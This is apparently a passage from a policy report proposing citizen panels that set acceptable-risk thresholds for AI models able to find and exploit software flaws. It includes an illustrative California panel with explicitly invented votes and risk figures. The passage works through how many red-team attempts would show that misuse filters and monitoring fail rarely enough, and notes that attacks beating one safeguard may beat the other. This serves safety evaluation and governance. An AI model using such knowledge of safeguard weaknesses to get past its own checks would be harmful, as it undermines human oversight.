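A panel could also set rules in advance for combining different risks. One established principle lets a system increase one risk if it reduces another by at least as much. Members might accept this for a model that causes some fraud but prevents more, and reject it if the people defrauded would not be the people protected. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies' policies mostly lack such rules or leave them unstated.

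The evidence for having a panel advise on a particular model is weak. Members would need a summary of the safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use). They would also need an independent expert's criticism of it, because a safety case cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of. They might have only days to reach a view while a company waited to launch. Advice on public release could also come too late for some risks, because companies often use their most advanced models internally first. South Korea's panel answered a yes-or-no question about two reactors, but its members had about a month and the main facts were public.

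### Checking whether assessors followed their rules

Reviewing an assessor's conduct requires less technical knowledge. Panel members could compare what an assessor did with the criteria it published beforehand, and ask about every difference. They would need dated copies of the criteria, a record of the decision, and a list of redactions with the reason for each.

The main obstacle is that companies' rules are often too vague to check. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say. Some commitments had also become weaker without a published explanation. A panel could start by asking for rules specific enough to check. Bagg's argument about oversight juries supports giving citizens this job, but no panel has yet tried it on an AI assessment.

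### An illustrative panel on AI hacking

The following design is an illustration with invented votes and risk estimates. It concerns models that can find and exploit software flaws without human help. Defenders could use these models to repair systems, and criminals could use them to attack systems.

California's Government Operations Agency convenes 60 residents chosen by lot. They serve for two years, and half are replaced each year. (In the first year, half serve a single year.) Their question is: "How much extra risk of a serious cyberattack should the public accept from models of this kind, and on what conditions?" They meet for four weekends:

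1. Members learn how such attacks work and practice comparing small risks. Organizers also give them a test report with a deliberate flaw, and count how many members notice it.
2. They question an assessor, an AI company, a critic who has built safety tests, a hospital's head of computing, and other witnesses of their own choosing.
3. They vote privately on a set of scenarios, discuss them, and vote again.
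4. They agree on conditions and write a report that includes any dissent.

The briefing has to cover benefits as well as dangers, and experts disagree about the balance. In a survey of 111 national security specialists for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 88% expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains to cyber defense, but 57% expected it to favor attackers in the near term.

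The scenarios describe a week-long shutdown of a region's hospitals that would not have happened without the models. Each figure covers all models of this kind together. The second vote goes as follows:

| Extra shutdowns expected | Accept | Accept only on conditions | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 10 years | 2 | 11 | 47 |
| One every 100 years | 9 | 28 | 23 |
| One every 1,000 years | 34 | 19 | 7 |
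| One every 10,000 years | 49 | 8 | 3 |

The organizers set the rule for counting votes before the vote. The upper threshold, one shutdown every 100 years, is the highest risk that fewer than half of the panelists refuse. The lower threshold, one every 1,000 years, is the highest risk that more than half accept without conditions. Between the two, a company must meet the panel's conditions, for example by giving the makers of widely used software three months with the model to fix flaws before anyone else can use it.

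Assessors now have to turn these thresholds into something they can test. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* calls the results key risk indicators, which measure the danger, and key control indicators, which measure the safeguards. If ten such models are in use, each gets a tenth of the upper limit, or one shutdown every 1,000 years. Suppose specialists estimate that 20 capable criminal groups a year will make a serious attempt to misuse a given model, and that 5% of those who get past its safeguards will cause a shutdown. If *f* is the fraction who get past, then:

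expected shutdowns per year = 20 × f × 0.05 = f

So *f* must be no more than 1 in 1,000. By the rule of thumb for tests with no failures, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 independent attempts, all unsuccessful, which is a lot to ask of expert attackers. A company could instead use two safeguards, a filter that fails at most 1 time in 30 and a monitoring system that misses at most 1 in 40 of the attempts that get past the filter. Together they would let through no more than 1 in 1,200. Demonstrating the two rates separately would take only about 210 attempts, though the overall confidence would fall to about 90%. But a trick that gets past the filter may also get past the monitoring, so the testers would have to check that the monitoring works against attacks that have beaten the filter.

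If the company restricted access to vetted security firms, perhaps only two criminal groups a year would get in, by stealing an account. It would then be acceptable for the safeguards to fail 1 time in 100, and about 300 attempts would be enough to show that they fail no more often than that. The panel's vote would thus lead to a practical rule that safeguards for general release must be ten times as reliable as those for restricted release.

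These criteria are only as reliable as the estimate of 20 groups. If the true number were 60, *f* would have to be at most 1 in 3,000. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires a safety margin for such uncertainties, though Ziosi and colleagues say that companies often leave it out.

The agency replies to each recommendation within 60 days. If it sets the upper threshold at one shutdown every 50 years, it must publish its reasons, admit that this doubles the permitted harm, and say whether it disagrees with the panel about facts or about values. It must also explain a stricter threshold, because that may delay tools defenders need.

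Each year the panel reviews the thresholds. A year without a shutdown would prove little, since even if the risk were one shutdown every 10 years, about nine years in ten would pass without one. Members check whether the estimates behind the criteria still hold, such as the number of serious attempts and how many got past the safeguards. Public opinion can also change quickly. According to the Lowy Institute, 64% of Australians say that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, up 12 points from 2024. New members vote on the old scenarios before they learn the previous result, and the agency publishes a log of every change.

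### Where a panel could fit in California and Europe

SB 813's working groups are the natural place for this panel in California. Their job includes gathering input on the "identification of standards". In an August letter opposing SB 813, the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, complained that the bill does not explain who formally identifies a standard or by what criteria. The agency could fill part of that gap by asking the working groups to respond to a panel's report before they recommend any standard involving a risk threshold. A panel that met in spring 2027 could report by the summer, several months before the agency's January 2028 deadline.

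An audit to an identified standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm, so a panel's threshold could eventually matter in court. The Business Software Alliance warns that using audits as evidence will push companies to get them for legal protection, even though they are voluntary. It also fears that California will depart from international standards. A threshold written by Californian citizens would strengthen both objections, but the agency could reduce the second by publishing the scenarios for other governments to reuse.

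In Europe, where a panel should contribute depends on the system. For high-risk uses such as ranking job applicants, a national standards body could convene a panel and submit its report as a comment at the Enquiry stage. The CEN and CENELEC shortcut leaves some comments for the next edition of a standard, so a panel could also report in time for that edition. A general-purpose model with strong hacking ability comes under the code of practice instead. The code lets companies express risk as a score, a table of probability and impact, or a numerical range. The EU's AI Office could ask a panel what a word such as "moderate" ought to mean.

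### Advice, shared decisions and vetoes

Ovadya and colleagues describe levels of power that an authority can give a democratic process. At the lowest level, the process gives advice, which the authority interprets as it likes. At the next level, the process produces a complete rule that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance. Above that, the result is binding, perhaps for a limited period such as two years. They warn that giving more power to a poorly designed process risks binding everyone to a bad decision.

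Panels should start by giving advice that the agency must answer, since no panel has yet set a threshold for an AI system. If the first panel's members caught the deliberate flaw and its thresholds proved usable, the agency could let later panels' thresholds take effect unless it openly overruled them.

A veto over individual releases would be much riskier. Members would need confidential evidence and would have to decide quickly, and companies would have a strong incentive to influence them. A panel could have more modest powers instead. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) mentions a proposed permanent citizens' body in Belgium that could decide whether to put a proposal to a referendum. Similarly, an AI panel might be able to order a public hearing or a second assessment, but not stop a release.

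A veto over weakening the thresholds is easier to defend. The panel would not need confidential information about any model, and the veto would apply where commercial pressure is strongest. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues reviewed stated that the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor built a dangerous model without equivalent protection. Whether one company's carelessness should entitle another to take more risk is a question about values, and a company in the race should not decide it.

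### Cost, speed, secrecy and borders

Paying 60 members $200 a day for eight days would cost $96,000. If organizers, witnesses and travel brought the total to five times that, the panel would cost $480,000 a year. That is slightly more than the value of the computing credits METR used to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. One panel could serve every developer of hacking-capable models, and the state could recover the cost through a levy on all of those developers.

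Companies release models too often for a panel to consider each one, so the panel should set thresholds for a type of model and meet again only when a new model brings a different kind of danger. Tech Policy Press's proposed council would similarly make choices that last two years, but a federal testing center could recall it if capabilities changed. The illustrative panel's limit covers all comparable models together because small risks accumulate, even if each release stays within its own limit. If each of 100 releases had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 9.5%.

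Setting thresholds in advance also avoids most of the secrecy problem. Members can decide how many hospital shutdowns are tolerable without seeing a working exploit. When they review a particular assessment, they could choose a technical adviser with security clearance to read the full report and confirm that the summary they were given is fair. They would still rely on an expert, but one whom neither the company nor the assessor had picked.

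Harm that crosses borders is harder to deal with. US nuclear regulators count the risk to people within 50 miles of a plant when they consider large accidents, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that a cyberattack can cause harm anywhere. A panel of Californians might accept a risk that falls mostly on hospitals in countries with older computers and fewer security staff. The organizers could tell members to count harm abroad equally, but the people exposed to it would still have no vote. Panels in several countries could judge the same scenarios, and assessors could then report which countries' thresholds a model meets. A company could not easily satisfy a strict country by blocking users there, because an attacker elsewhere could still use the model against that country's hospitals.
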